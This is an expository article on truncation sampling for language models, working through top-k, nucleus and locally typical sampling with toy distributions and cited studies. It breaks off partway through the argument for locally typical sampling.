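# Truncation sampling rules for language models: nucleus, locally typical and eta sampling

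## Next-token distributions and the idea of a truncation rule

A language model generates text one token at a time, and truncation sampling removes part of the vocabulary before each token is randomly drawn. Top-k sampling, the simplest truncation rule, dates from 2018. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, followed in 2019, and locally typical sampling and eta sampling by the end of 2022. In *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*, Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2025) write that top-k and top-p are a default or an option in many popular systems, including the GPT series, Gemini and Claude, and that people rarely sample from a trained model without some such adjustment.

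### Tokens, scores and softmax

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a fixed list called its vocabulary. Vocabularies have grown. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early research on truncation, had about 50,000 tokens, while Llama 3 has 128,000 and Gemma 3 has 262,000, according to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026). Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320, and *One Byte, One Token* (2026) puts its average at 4.35 bytes per token on English text, or a little over four characters.

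At each step the network turns the text so far into one real number per token, the token's score or logit. The softmax function converts scores into probabilities. With s(x) for the score of token x and q(x) for its probability,

q(x) = exp(s(x)) / Σ exp(s(y)),

where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy case with four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The scores are 1.2 for *all*, 0.9 for *the*, 0.1 for *your* and −0.5 for *that*, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Since an exponential is never zero, every token in a real vocabulary keeps some chance of coming next, however absurd it would be in context.

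Temperature (T) divides the scores before softmax, so exp(s(x)/T) replaces exp(s(x)) in the formula. In the toy case, T = 0.5 raises the probability of *all* from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers that of *that* from 0.08 to 0.02. At T = 0.1, *all* has probability 0.95, and at T = 10 the four words have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, and as T grows, the distribution approaches uniform. Columbia University's *Lec 10*, a set of lecture notes on text generation, does not count temperature as a truncation method because it never changes the order of the tokens or sets a probability to zero. Temperature does, however, affect which tokens some truncation rules keep.

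### Greedy decoding and plain sampling

Decoding is the step that selects a token from the model's next-token distribution. The token is added to the context, the model computes a new distribution, and the loop repeats until an end-of-text token is selected or the text reaches a length limit.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. The same context therefore yields the same text on every run, barring small numerical differences, and Jurafsky and Martin describe that text as generic and often quite repetitive. Plain sampling, also called ancestral or pure sampling, draws each token with the probability the model gave it. In the toy case it would produce *all* about 44 times in 100 and *that* about 8 times. The idea of sampling text this way goes back to Claude Shannon in 1948.

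Plain sampling can spoil text by drawing from the tail, the tens of thousands of tokens to which the model gives low probability. Each is rarely drawn, but their probabilities add up. If 1% of the probability at every step sits on tokens that would spoil the text, the chance of drawing at least one of them over 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A bad token also affects later predictions, because it stays in the context. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) gave this as a reason to restrict sampling, since the model has not seen such mistakes in training. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, blamed the tail for the incoherent text that plain sampling produced with GPT-2.

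This may apply less to newer models. According to Columbia University's notes, plain sampling improves as models get stronger and training data gets cleaner, which leaves less for truncation to correct.

### Surprisal, entropy and exp(−h)

Several truncation rules use quantities from information theory. The surprisal of a token is −ln q(x), the negative natural logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 1 has surprisal 0, and surprisal rises as the probability falls. In the toy case, the surprisals are 0.82 nats for *all*, 1.11 for *the*, 1.90 for *your* and 2.53 for *that*.

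The entropy (h) of a distribution is its expected surprisal,

h = −Σ q(x) ln q(x).

For the four words, this comes to 0.44 × 0.82 + 0.33 × 1.11 + 0.15 × 1.90 + 0.08 × 2.53, or about 1.21 nats. Entropy is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads across more tokens.

Entropy is easier to interpret when converted to a probability. A uniform distribution over N tokens has entropy h = ln N, so each token has probability 1/N = exp(−h). For any other distribution, exp(−h) is the probability each token would have in a uniform distribution with the same entropy, and its reciprocal, exp(h), is the effective number of candidates. In the toy case, exp(−h) ≈ 0.30 and exp(h) ≈ 3.4, so the uncertainty is equivalent to an even choice among about 3.4 words.

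*Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) states as a lemma that the most probable token always has a probability of at least exp(−h). No token has a lower surprisal than the top token, so the average surprisal h is at least −ln q(top), which rearranges to q(top) ≥ exp(−h). In the toy case, q(top) is 0.44 and exp(−h) is 0.30. The second token and any later one can have probabilities below exp(−h).

Temperature can also be interpreted in terms of entropy. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) treats decoding as choosing a distribution over tokens and then sampling from it. Softmax at temperature T is the distribution over the vocabulary that maximises the expected score plus T times the entropy. At T = 0 only the score counts, so the optimum is greedy decoding. A higher T gives entropy more weight, which makes the distribution more spread out.

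### Selection functions and renormalisation

Let V be the vocabulary and Δ(V) the set of all probability distributions over it. A selection function is a map

S: Δ(V) → 2^V \ {∅},

which takes each next-token distribution to a non-empty subset of the vocabulary. The subset it selects at a given step is the kept set, A = S(q). This is the definition in Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*. An earlier version from Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, allows any subset, the empty one included. The kept set goes by several names in the literature: allowed set, accepted set, active set, truncation set.

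S depends only on the probabilities. If two contexts produce the same list of probabilities over different words, a rule of this kind makes the same cut in both (ties aside), whatever the words mean.

Two steps follow, and all truncation rules share them. The first sets the probability of every token outside A to zero. The second divides the remaining probabilities by their sum Z, the kept mass, so that they again add up to 1:

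q_A(x) = q(x) / Z for x in A, and 0 otherwise, with Z = Σ q(x) over A.

In the toy case, a rule that keeps *all* and *the* has a kept mass of 0.77. Their probabilities become 0.44/0.77 ≈ 0.57 and 0.33/0.77 ≈ 0.43, still in a ratio of 4 to 3, and the next token is drawn from this two-word distribution. Greedy decoding is the truncation rule that keeps only the top token, and plain sampling is the one that keeps every token.

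Noarov and colleagues construct alternatives to division by Z that also make the kept probabilities sum to 1, for example by shifting extra weight towards the larger ones. One reason to divide by Z is that, among all distributions r confined to the kept set, q_A has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution q, Σ r(x) ln(r(x)/q(x)). This minimum equals −ln Z, so a rule that may keep only a certain number of tokens stays closest to the model in this sense by keeping the most probable ones, since they have the largest Z.

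If every token of a text is in the kept set, truncation multiplies the text's original probability by 1/Z once per token, with a different Z each time. A text with even one token outside the kept set has probability zero. As Meister and colleagues point out, a truncated model can therefore have infinite perplexity. Perplexity is the standard measure of how badly a model predicts real text, so truncation makes a model worse by that measure even if it improves the text the model generates.

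### Four test distributions

Rules are easiest to compare on small distributions that a reader can check by hand. The four here cover the main shapes, and any unlisted token has probability zero.

| Name | Probabilities | h (nats) | exp(−h) | exp(h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAKED | 0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005, 0.003, 0.002 | 0.220 | 0.803 | 1.2 |
| STEPPED | 0.40, 0.10, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06, 0.055, 0.045, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 2.028 | 0.132 | 7.6 |
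| UNIFORM | 10,000 tokens at 0.0001 | 9.210 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| HEAVY-TAILED | one token at 0.6 and 4,000 at 0.0001 | 3.991 | 0.0185 | 54 |

PEAKED resembles a context with one obvious continuation. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) report in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that GPT-2 gave *is* a probability of 0.96 after the words "My name". STEPPED has one most likely token and several plausible alternatives. UNIFORM is an idealised version of a very open context, such as the start of a sentence.

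HEAVY-TAILED is the difficult case because each of its 4,000 small tokens comes up on average once in 10,000 draws, yet together they account for 40% of draws. Its entropy also describes its shape poorly. The entropy gives an effective number of 54 candidates, but the distribution has one strong candidate and 4,000 very weak ones. No token has a probability near exp(−h) = 0.0185.

### Top-k and the problem of a fixed k

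Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. With k = 1 it is greedy decoding, and with k equal to the vocabulary size it is plain sampling. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* used top-k sampling with k = 10 to write stories and found it substantially more effective than beam search, which looks for a high-probability sequence and tended to produce common phrases and repetition.

Ties need a convention. Noarov and colleagues break them arbitrarily. Garcés Arias and colleagues give every tied token the rank of the last member of its group, so that tied tokens stay or go together. Taken literally, their convention leaves top-k with k = 10 nothing to keep on UNIFORM, where all tokens share rank 10,000. With arbitrary tie-breaking, k = 10 gives these results:

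| Distribution | Tokens kept | Kept mass | Factor 1/Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEAKED | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 |
| STEPPED | 10 of 12 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| UNIFORM | 10 of 10,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| HEAVY-TAILED | 10 of 4,001 | 0.6009 | 1.66 |

The rule leaves PEAKED unchanged. A real model gives every token some probability, so on a similarly peaked distribution the rule would keep nine tokens besides the most likely one, whether or not any of them made sense. On UNIFORM, it discards 9,990 tokens that are just as probable as the ten it keeps, and makes each of those ten a thousand times more probable than it was under the model.

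Raising k to 1,000 still cuts UNIFORM severely, to a tenth of its tokens, and on HEAVY-TAILED the rule now keeps 999 of the weak tokens. Together they hold 0.0999 of the kept mass of 0.6999, so about one draw in seven selects a weak token. Renormalisation raises the probability of each from 0.0001 to about 0.00014. Holtzman and colleagues made this objection in 2019, arguing that a small k risks bland text where many words would be suitable, while a large k admits inappropriate candidates and makes them more likely.

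The objection matters because next-token distributions vary greatly in shape. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) sampled a million tokens of chain-of-thought reasoning, the working that a model writes out before its answer, and found the 80th percentile of entropy at 0.672. Four positions in five are thus well below STEPPED, and many are presumably close to PEAKED. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar skew in two collections of mathematical reasoning, with only the top 0.5% of tokens above roughly 1.6. Ordinary web text is more varied. In *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's next-token distributions had an entropy above 5 in a non-negligible number of web contexts. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, report that training after the initial stage often sharpens a model's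 distributions, so that only a few tokens survive truncation at each step. For a sharpened model working on mathematics, the choice of k may make little difference at most positions, but at the others it still fixes the number of options in advance.

### Rank caps, mass budgets and probability floors

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, whatever their total probability. Two other kinds of criterion let the number of tokens kept vary with the distribution.

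Under a mass budget, tokens are added until their total probability reaches a set level, so the number kept can range from one to almost the whole vocabulary. The rule must also set the order in which tokens are added. Nucleus sampling adds the most probable tokens first, while locally typical sampling uses a different order.

A probability floor keeps every token above a minimum probability. Epsilon sampling uses a constant floor, while eta sampling uses one that can fall as entropy rises. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) describes a more recent rule, min-p, which sets the floor at a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. Since probabilities sum to 1, fewer than 1/f tokens can lie above a floor f. For example, a floor of 0.001 keeps fewer than 1,000 tokens, however flat the distribution is.

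The toy case shows how the last two kinds differ. A floor of 0.1 keeps *your*, which has a probability of 0.15. A mass budget of 0.75 that starts from the most probable token removes it, because *all* and *the* already total 0.77. Whether a token is kept under a constant floor depends only on its own probability, while under a mass budget it depends on the total probability of the tokens ahead of it. Garcés Arias and colleagues make this their main distinction, with rank caps and mass budgets on one side and probability floors on the other.

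Unlike the other two kinds of rule, a floor can exclude every token. With a floor of 0.5, none of the four words in the toy case qualifies. According to Columbia University's notes, the usual remedy is to generate the most probable token at that step, and with this fallback a floor satisfies the definition of a selection function. In a very flat distribution, where the model rates many continuations about equally, even the top token can fall below a floor that is set too high, and sampling then becomes greedy decoding.

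## Nucleus (top-p) sampling

Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a set level p. Holtzman and colleagues introduced it in 2019 and published the final paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. They named the kept set the nucleus, and the name top-p comes from the parameter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for p. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the rule has largely replaced top-k in practice.

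### Definition and algorithm

For a next-token distribution q and a level p between 0 and 1, the nucleus A is the smallest subset of the vocabulary for which

Σ q(x) ≥ p, with the sum running over A.

"Smallest" means fewest tokens, and more than one set can tie for smallest. In the toy case, where *all* has probability 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08, no single word reaches p = 0.5, but *all* reaches it together with any one of the other three. Holtzman and colleagues add that the rule takes the highest-probability tokens, so the nucleus here is *all* and *the*. Later definitions, such as those of Hewitt and colleagues and Ji and colleagues, include the sorted order from the start.

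The algorithm has four steps:

1. Sort the tokens from most to least probable.
2. Add up their probabilities in that order.
3. Stop at the first token that brings the total to p or more, and keep it along with every token before it.
4. Divide the kept probabilities by their total, Z, and draw the next token from the result.

The running totals in the toy case are 0.44, 0.77 and 0.92, so with p = 0.9 the rule keeps *all*, *the* and *your*. Dividing by 0.92 gives them probabilities of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16.

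On PEAKED with p = 0.95, top-p keeps only the most probable token, because its probability of 0.96 already exceeds the threshold. Renormalisation then raises that probability to 1. A version of the rule that dropped the token that crosses the threshold would have no tokens left to sample here. Top-p is the same as greedy decoding at every step where the top token has a probability of at least p. Keras, a widely used neural-network library, sets p to 0.1 by default in its *TopPSampler*. At that setting, top-p is greedy on PEAKED, STEPPED and HEAVY-TAILED, and keeps more than one token (about 1,000) only on UNIFORM.

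Because the kept mass is at least p, the factor 1/Z cannot exceed 1/p, which is about 1.05 at p = 0.95. Top-k has no such limit, and with k = 10 it multiplied the surviving probabilities on UNIFORM by 1,000. The kept mass can be well above p when the last token added has a large probability. Across the five open models that Garcés Arias and colleagues tested, the kept mass averaged 0.72 at p = 0.6, 0.92 at p = 0.9 and 0.96 at p = 0.95. The average number of tokens kept rose much faster, from 7 to 86 to 211.

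### Ties and the wording of the threshold

On UNIFORM, a nucleus at p = 0.95 needs 9,500 of the 10,000 tokens, and their probabilities don't determine which 500 to drop. Ji and colleagues allow any choice among tokens tied at the cut-off, so in practice the choice depends on how the software sorts equal values. If tied tokens had to be kept or dropped together, the smallest set to reach 0.95 would be the whole vocabulary.

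Sources also differ on whether the total must reach p or exceed it. Holtzman and colleagues use "≥" in the formula but "exceeds" in the sentence that explains it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* does the same. Keras specifies a sum greater than p. The two readings differ only when a running total equals p exactly. On STEPPED at p = 0.9, the first eight tokens sum to 0.90, so "reaches" keeps eight, while "exceeds" adds a ninth and brings the kept mass to 0.94. Exact matches are rare with a real model, and floating-point rounding may determine the result anyway. The wording matters more at p = 1. If the total must reach p, the rule keeps every token and becomes plain sampling. If it must exceed p, the code needs a special case, because no total can exceed 1.

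### The argument for a nucleus

Holtzman and colleagues argued for nucleus sampling by pointing to the failures of two alternatives, searching for the most probable text and sampling from the whole distribution.

Decoding that maximises likelihood tends to produce dull or looping text. "The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" illustrates this with GPT-2 Large, then a leading model, prompted with the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with 32 candidate sequences produced a passage that repeatedly named a Mexican university. With 64 or more candidates, the model stopped generating straight after the prompt. The more thorough search gave a worse result, which suggests that the problem was the goal of maximising likelihood.

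Human text is not the most probable text under a language model. When Holtzman and colleagues plotted the probability the model gave to each successive token, the probabilities for human writing swung between high and low, while those for beam search output stayed high. They conjectured that this is a property of language and not a defect of the model, citing the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that people avoid stating the obvious. If they are right, even a perfect model would write unnaturally by always choosing the most likely continuation, so some form of sampling is necessary.

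Sampling from the whole distribution also draws from its unreliable tail. On the unicorn prompt, plain sampling gave a disjointed story about "Bolivian Cavalleros". The published paper attributes such failures to low-probability tokens whose combined probability is too high. If the tail holds 5% of the probability at every step, the chance that 200 tokens all avoid it is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The expected number of tail draws is ten, and the first is more likely than not to come within 14 tokens. Holtzman and colleagues argued in an early version of the paper that a single nonsensical token could spoil what follows, because language models rely too heavily on the most recent context.

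"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" concluded that a decoder should sample, but only from tokens for which the model's predictions are trustworthy. It identified these as the small set holding the vast majority of the probability, usually between one and a thousand tokens. Nucleus sampling performed best overall in the paper's own tests on GPT-2. Mistral AI's current documentation gives much the same rationale for top-p, saying that it preserves some diversity while completely removing the possibility of very bad tokens.

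### How unreliable the tail is

The figure of 0.00004 is based on draws from the tail, which need not be mistakes. If a model's probabilities were perfect, human text would also contain a token from the 5% tail about once in every 20 tokens. The argument therefore works only if the tail as a whole has too much probability or its probability is on the wrong tokens.

The early version of the paper offered a measurement, but it does not establish either. It counted as tail every token less probable than the one the writer had actually used, and found that this tail held 0.31 of the probability on average (the model was the original GPT, from 2018, and the texts were stories). A perfect model would also produce a large number by this measure. If the writer's token and a second token are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that the second is the less probable of the two is

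(1 − Σ q(x)²) / 2,

ignoring ties between different tokens. For the toy case this comes to 0.33. An average of 0.31 is what one might see from a model with nothing wrong with it.

A better test is how often the nucleus contains the word a human wrote. In the early version, the share of words it contained was almost exactly p when p was high. Garcés Arias and colleagues, working with newer models, found 8.8% of human tokens outside the nucleus at p = 0.9, where the rule removed about 8% of the probability. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, tested Meta's OPT models on Wikipedia and found that a nucleus at p = 0.9 contained the correct word less than 90% of the time, so OPT gave the tail too little probability. None of these results supports the argument's claim that models give the tail too much probability overall, at least when the preceding text is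 human-written.

A weaker form of the argument can still hold, because a model could give the tail the right total probability and still spread it over words that nobody would write. Earlier work cited in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* found that low-probability tokens correlate with large epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Errors may also build up as a model continues its own output. GPT-2 Large gave text from plain sampling a lower probability than human text, whereas for a perfect model the two would match on average. Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to unlikely tokens creating contexts from which the model could not easily recover. This seems to be the best evidence for truncating GPT-2's distribution, but it does not show where to cut.

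### Whether a fixed mass marks the boundary

Suppose that at some step the bad tokens have total probability b and all rank below the good tokens. Even in this case, the most favourable for top-p, the rule separates the two groups correctly only if b is close to 1 − p. With p = 0.95 and b = 0.01, it can remove good tokens with a total probability of up to 0.04. With p = 0.95 and b = 0.20, it keeps bad tokens with a total probability of at least 0.15. The original argument does not imply that b is the same at every step.

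The rule gives little protection on HEAVY-TAILED. At p = 0.9, the nucleus contains the strong token and 3,000 of the 4,000 weak ones, so the share of draws that land on a weak token falls only from 40% to 33%. If the weak tokens are nonsense, Mistral AI's "completely" is too strong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also lists low-quality tokens at the edge of the nucleus among the method's drawbacks. If the weak tokens are instead surnames that would all fit the sentence, the rule has discarded a thousand of them for no good reason.

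Ravfogel and colleagues measured how much p must vary for the nucleus to contain the correct word as often as intended. They ran OPT models of 125 million to 30 billion parameters on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, which gave 245,923 next-token distributions, and sorted these by entropy into ten equal groups. They recorded the running total of probability at which each correct word entered the sorted list, then chose the threshold for each group that would include 90% of its correct words. The model was overconfident in every group, so the threshold always had to be above 0.9. The gap was widest where entropy was lowest and the model appeared most certain. Larger models were moderately worse.

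But correcting for this made little difference to the generated text. With a threshold that depended on entropy, the 350-million-parameter model scored 0.933 on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a set of generated texts matches human texts in quality and variety. With ordinary top-p at 0.9, it scored 0.920. On BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, ordinary top-p scored slightly higher, at 0.843 against 0.840. A nucleus whose p is inaccurate as a probability can apparently still produce text of about the same quality.

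### Cutting probable tokens

In 2022, Hewitt and colleagues raised the main objection to top-p, which is that it can cut a token with a probability as high as 1 − p merely because more probable tokens already add up to p. At p = 0.95, for example, it can cut a token with a 5% chance of coming next. A cut token can't have a probability above 1 − p, because the kept tokens together hold at least p.

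Their examples use GPT-2 Large with p = 0.95 at the start of a document. After "My name", *is* had a probability of 0.96, which exceeded p on its own, so top-p could produce nothing else. The tokens it removed included *'s*, *was*, *isn* (the start of *isn't*) and the comma, all of which can continue a normal sentence. After "Donald", *Trump* also had a probability of 0.96, so top-p could not name any other Donald.

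Hewitt and colleagues compare the lost probability with a uniform guess, which would give each token in a vocabulary of 50,000 a probability of 0.00002. A probability of 0.05 is 2,500 times as high. They argue that noise spread across so many tokens is unlikely to give any single one that much probability, so a token with a 4% or 5% chance probably has it because the model has learned that the token fits. The objection depends on the noise being spread out. If a model's errors instead concentrated on a few plausible but wrong tokens, a fairly high probability would be weaker evidence that a token belonged.

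Top-p is also inconsistent across contexts. On PEAKED at p = 0.95, it removes a token with a probability of 0.02, while on UNIFORM it keeps 9,500 tokens, each 200 times less probable. With GPT-2, top-p similarly allowed more than ten thousand continuations after the single word "The" but only one after "My name".

Raising p makes nucleus sampling truncate PEAKED less severely, but it also lets in more weak tokens on HEAVY-TAILED. At p = 0.99, the nucleus on PEAKED grows from one token to three, while the nucleus on HEAVY-TAILED includes 3,900 of the 4,000 weak tokens.

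In a single document, the loss may be hard to notice, since *Trump* would have followed "Donald" 96 times in 100 anyway. Over many documents, the loss is systematic because top-p removes the same alternatives every time. Hewitt and colleagues warn that truncation in general can stop a model from mentioning names and topics that are already rare. Ravfogel and colleagues found that OPT models were overconfident particularly where the correct word was a function word (a grammatical word such as *is* or *the*), because the models put too much probability on a small set of these words. There, top-p can discard alternatives that are more common in real text than the model predicts.

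### When strictness helps

The same behaviour is useful when there is one right answer. Hewitt and colleagues also gave GPT-2 Large a prompt that listed countries with their capitals. Top-p allowed only the correct capital, while epsilon and eta sampling also allowed continuations that broke the pattern. They accepted that top-p may be better for answering questions. In a simpler example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, *4* has 99% of the probability after "2 + 2 =", so top-p at 0.9 keeps only *4*.

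The benefit grows with the length of the answer. If a solution has 50 tokens and each correct token has a probability of 0.96, plain sampling has a 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%, chance of producing the whole sequence. Top-p at 0.95 produces it every time, because it keeps only the correct token at each step. Plain sampling would reach the right answer more than 13% of the time, since some departures from the sequence would be harmless rewordings. Top-p also always chooses a wrong token if that token has a probability of 0.95 or more.

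A truncation rule should be lenient after "My name" and strict after the capitals prompt, yet both prompts can give one token a probability of 0.96. If the rest of the two distributions also match, a rule that depends only on the probabilities must treat them the same way. Whoever sets p for the task has to decide how strict to be.

*Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) argues that no fixed threshold suits every position. Its method applies a cut-off to the model's scores, pruning more where entropy is low and less where it is high. Ravfogel and colleagues' calibration would do the opposite at low entropy, where it raises p the most. But the adaptive method is meant to produce good long-form reasoning, while the calibration is meant to produce a nucleus that contains the human word as often as p implies. Even for reasoning, the best truncation strength varied with the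 task, the answer's length limit and the stage of training, so the adaptive method selects from a list of strengths instead of fixing one in advance.

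## Locally typical sampling

Locally typical sampling keeps the tokens whose surprisal is closest to the entropy of the distribution, adding them until their total probability reaches a set level τ. Nucleus sampling also uses a total probability limit, but locally typical sampling does not start from the most probable token and can leave it out. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues proposed the rule in *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), and the final paper appeared in the computational linguistics journal TACL in 2023. They derived the rule from the typical set in information theory and from research on how people spread information over the words they use.

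### Typical sequences

Meister and colleagues introduce the typical set with a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but most people would be surprised by it and expect roughly 60 heads and 40 tails. Any particular sequence with 60 heads is about 11 million times less likely than 100 heads. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and their combined probability is 8%, while the probability of 100 heads is only 6.5 × 10⁻²³.

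The typical set captures this by comparing a sequence's average surprisal with the entropy. Heads has a surprisal of 0.511 nats and tails 0.916, and the entropy of a toss is 0.673. A sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails averages exactly 0.673, while 100 heads average 0.511. For a tolerance δ, the typical set contains every sequence of n symbols for which

| −(1/n) ln P(x₁ … xₙ) − H | < δ,

where H is the entropy rate, the long-run entropy per symbol. With δ = 0.05, the typical set for 100 tosses consists of the sequences with 48 to 72 heads, which hold about 99% of the probability. The sequence of 100 heads lies well outside, at a distance of 0.16. As n grows, the typical set's share of the probability approaches 1 for any tolerance, however small.

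### From whole sequences to single tokens

Meister and colleagues argue that confining generated text to the model's typical set does not improve it. Plain sampling from a suitable source already produces a typical sequence almost always, if the sequence is long enough, yet plain sampling from GPT-2 gave incoherent text. They suggest that the incoherence comes from differences between the model and human language, in which case the model's typical set is the wrong target.

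Their other reason is that the definition assumes a stationary and ergodic source, and a language model that stops for good at an end-of-text token is not ergodic. A source is stationary if the next symbol's probabilities do not depend on its position, and ergodic if one long sample reveals the source's statistics.

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version of the result that does not need stationarity. In a long text that a model generates, the average surprisal approaches the average entropy of the next-token distributions along that text. They checked this with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and it held even for very long outputs that were ungrammatical or repetitive, so a text can be typical of a model and still be bad.

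An average also lets opposite errors cancel. A sentence could contain a nearly impossible word and make up for it with several very predictable ones. Citing research on grammaticality judgments, Meister and colleagues argue that an ideal sentence would not make this trade, and they apply the condition to each token separately. With qₜ for the next-token distribution at step t and hₜ for its entropy, the locally typical set contains every sequence for which

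| −ln qₜ(xₜ) − hₜ | < δ at every step t.

If the symbols are independent and identically distributed, as coin tosses are, every step has the same entropy. If every deviation is smaller than δ, their average is too, so the locally typical set is a subset of the typical set. The proof covers only this case. In general, the two sets have no strong theoretical relationship, because the entropies along a text may average to something far from H. The subset relation still holds under the definition that Mudireddy and colleagues use, because that definition compares a text with the entropies along that same text.

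The coin example no longer works when the condition applies to each toss instead of the whole sequence. The information content of heads differs from the entropy by 0.162 nats, and that of tails by 0.243. With δ below 0.162, no sequence is locally typical. With δ between 0.162 and 0.243, only the sequence of 100 heads is, and with a larger δ every sequence is. So no value of δ includes the sequences with about 60 heads while excluding the sequence of 100 heads. A language model has far more than two options at each step, so some tokens will often have information content close to the entropy, but the definition does not guarantee this.

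### The algorithm

The sampling rule turns local typicality into a procedure for one next-token distribution q with entropy h:

1. Compute h.
2. For each token, compute the distance between its surprisal and the entropy, | −ln q(x) − h |.
3. Sort the tokens from the smallest distance to the largest.
4. Add up their probabilities in that order, and stop at the first token that brings the total to τ or more.
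5. Renormalise and draw the next token.

The distance depends on the ratio between a token's probability and exp(−h), so a token with twice that probability and a token with half of it are both ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, away. Sorting takes most of the running time, as it does in the usual implementation of top-p, so the two rules run at about the same speed.

STEPPED has an entropy of 2.03 nats, and exp(−h) is 0.132. The rule considers its tokens in this order:

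| Order | Probability | Surprisal | Distance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 2.41 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 2.53 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 2.66 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 2.81 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.055 | 2.90 | 0.87 | 0.455 |
| 7 | 0.045 | 3.10 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 0.90 |

At τ = 0.2, the combined probability of the first two tokens falls just short of the threshold, so the rule adds a third and stops. It keeps the tokens with probabilities 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, which are renormalized to 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The most probable token, four times as likely as the next, is excluded because it comes eighth in the order.

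The top token's probability is never below exp(−h), so the rule drops this token only for being too predictable. How often this can happen depends on τ, because a dropped token's probability is at most 1 − τ, just as it is at most 1 − p in nucleus sampling. This limit is 0.8 at τ = 0.2 but only 0.05 at τ = 0.95. On STEPPED, locally typical sampling at τ = 0.95 keeps the same ten tokens as top-p at p = 0.95.

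The choice of τ therefore largely determines whether the rule behaves distinctively. In their 2022 experiments, Meister and colleagues got the best results with τ = 0.2 for stories and 0.95 for news summaries, and human raters scored the output about the same as that of other sampling methods. Hewitt and colleagues chose 0.92 for generating web text with GPT-2 Large. In their measurements on GPT-2 XL, the rule behaved like top-p where entropy was low and preserved more of the entropy where it was high. They thought this was probably because the rule cuts the uneven top of a flat distribution and keeps the more uniform middle.

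### A mismatch with the stated objective

Meister and colleagues also define the kept set as the solution to an optimisation problem. Among all subsets A of the vocabulary with a total probability of at least τ, it is the one that minimises

Σ | −ln q(x) − h |, with the sum running over A.

The sorting procedure does not always find this solution. A counterexample, not taken from the paper, has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy is 1.21 nats, and the distances are 0.52, 0.17, 0.87 and 0.87. At τ = 0.45, the procedure takes the token at 0.25 first. Because 0.25 is less than τ, it then adds the token at 0.5, which brings the sum of the distances to 0.69. The token at 0.5 alone would have been enough, with a distance of 0.52.

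The result is more awkward for STEPPED at τ = 0.2, because the stated objective selects only the top token, which the procedure leaves out. Sampling under the objective therefore becomes greedy decoding at this step. The top token has a probability of 0.40, which exceeds τ, and a distance of 1.11, whereas the distances of the three tokens that the procedure keeps sum to 1.15. No other single token, and no pair without the top token, reaches 0.2.

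The mismatch arises because every token adds to the sum, so the objective favours small sets of probable tokens. The procedure sorts tokens only by their distance from the entropy, and it minimises the largest distance in the kept set instead of the total. The tokens ahead of the last one added have a total probability below τ, so any set that reaches τ must include a token at least as far from the entropy as that last one. This matches the paper's verbal description, in which the rule keeps tokens within a certain range of the entropy. Hewitt and colleagues also define the rule by the sorting procedure. The error therefore seems to be in the formula, and the published experiments presumably used the procedure.

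Text from locally typical sampling may not be locally typical for a tolerance δ chosen in advance. The locally typical set uses the same δ at every step, whereas the sampling procedure fixes τ and widens the range around the entropy until the tokens in it have a total probability of at least τ. On STEPPED, the furthest token it keeps is 0.50 nats from the entropy at τ = 0.2 and 1.48 nats at τ = 0.95. On HEAVY-TAILED, the nearest token is 3.48 nats from the entropy, and the procedure keeps it at any τ.

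### The argument from human language

The case for the rule has three premises:

1. People spread information evenly when they speak or write, and avoid words that carry very much or very little of it.
2. In human text, each token's surprisal is therefore close to the entropy of the distribution it came from.
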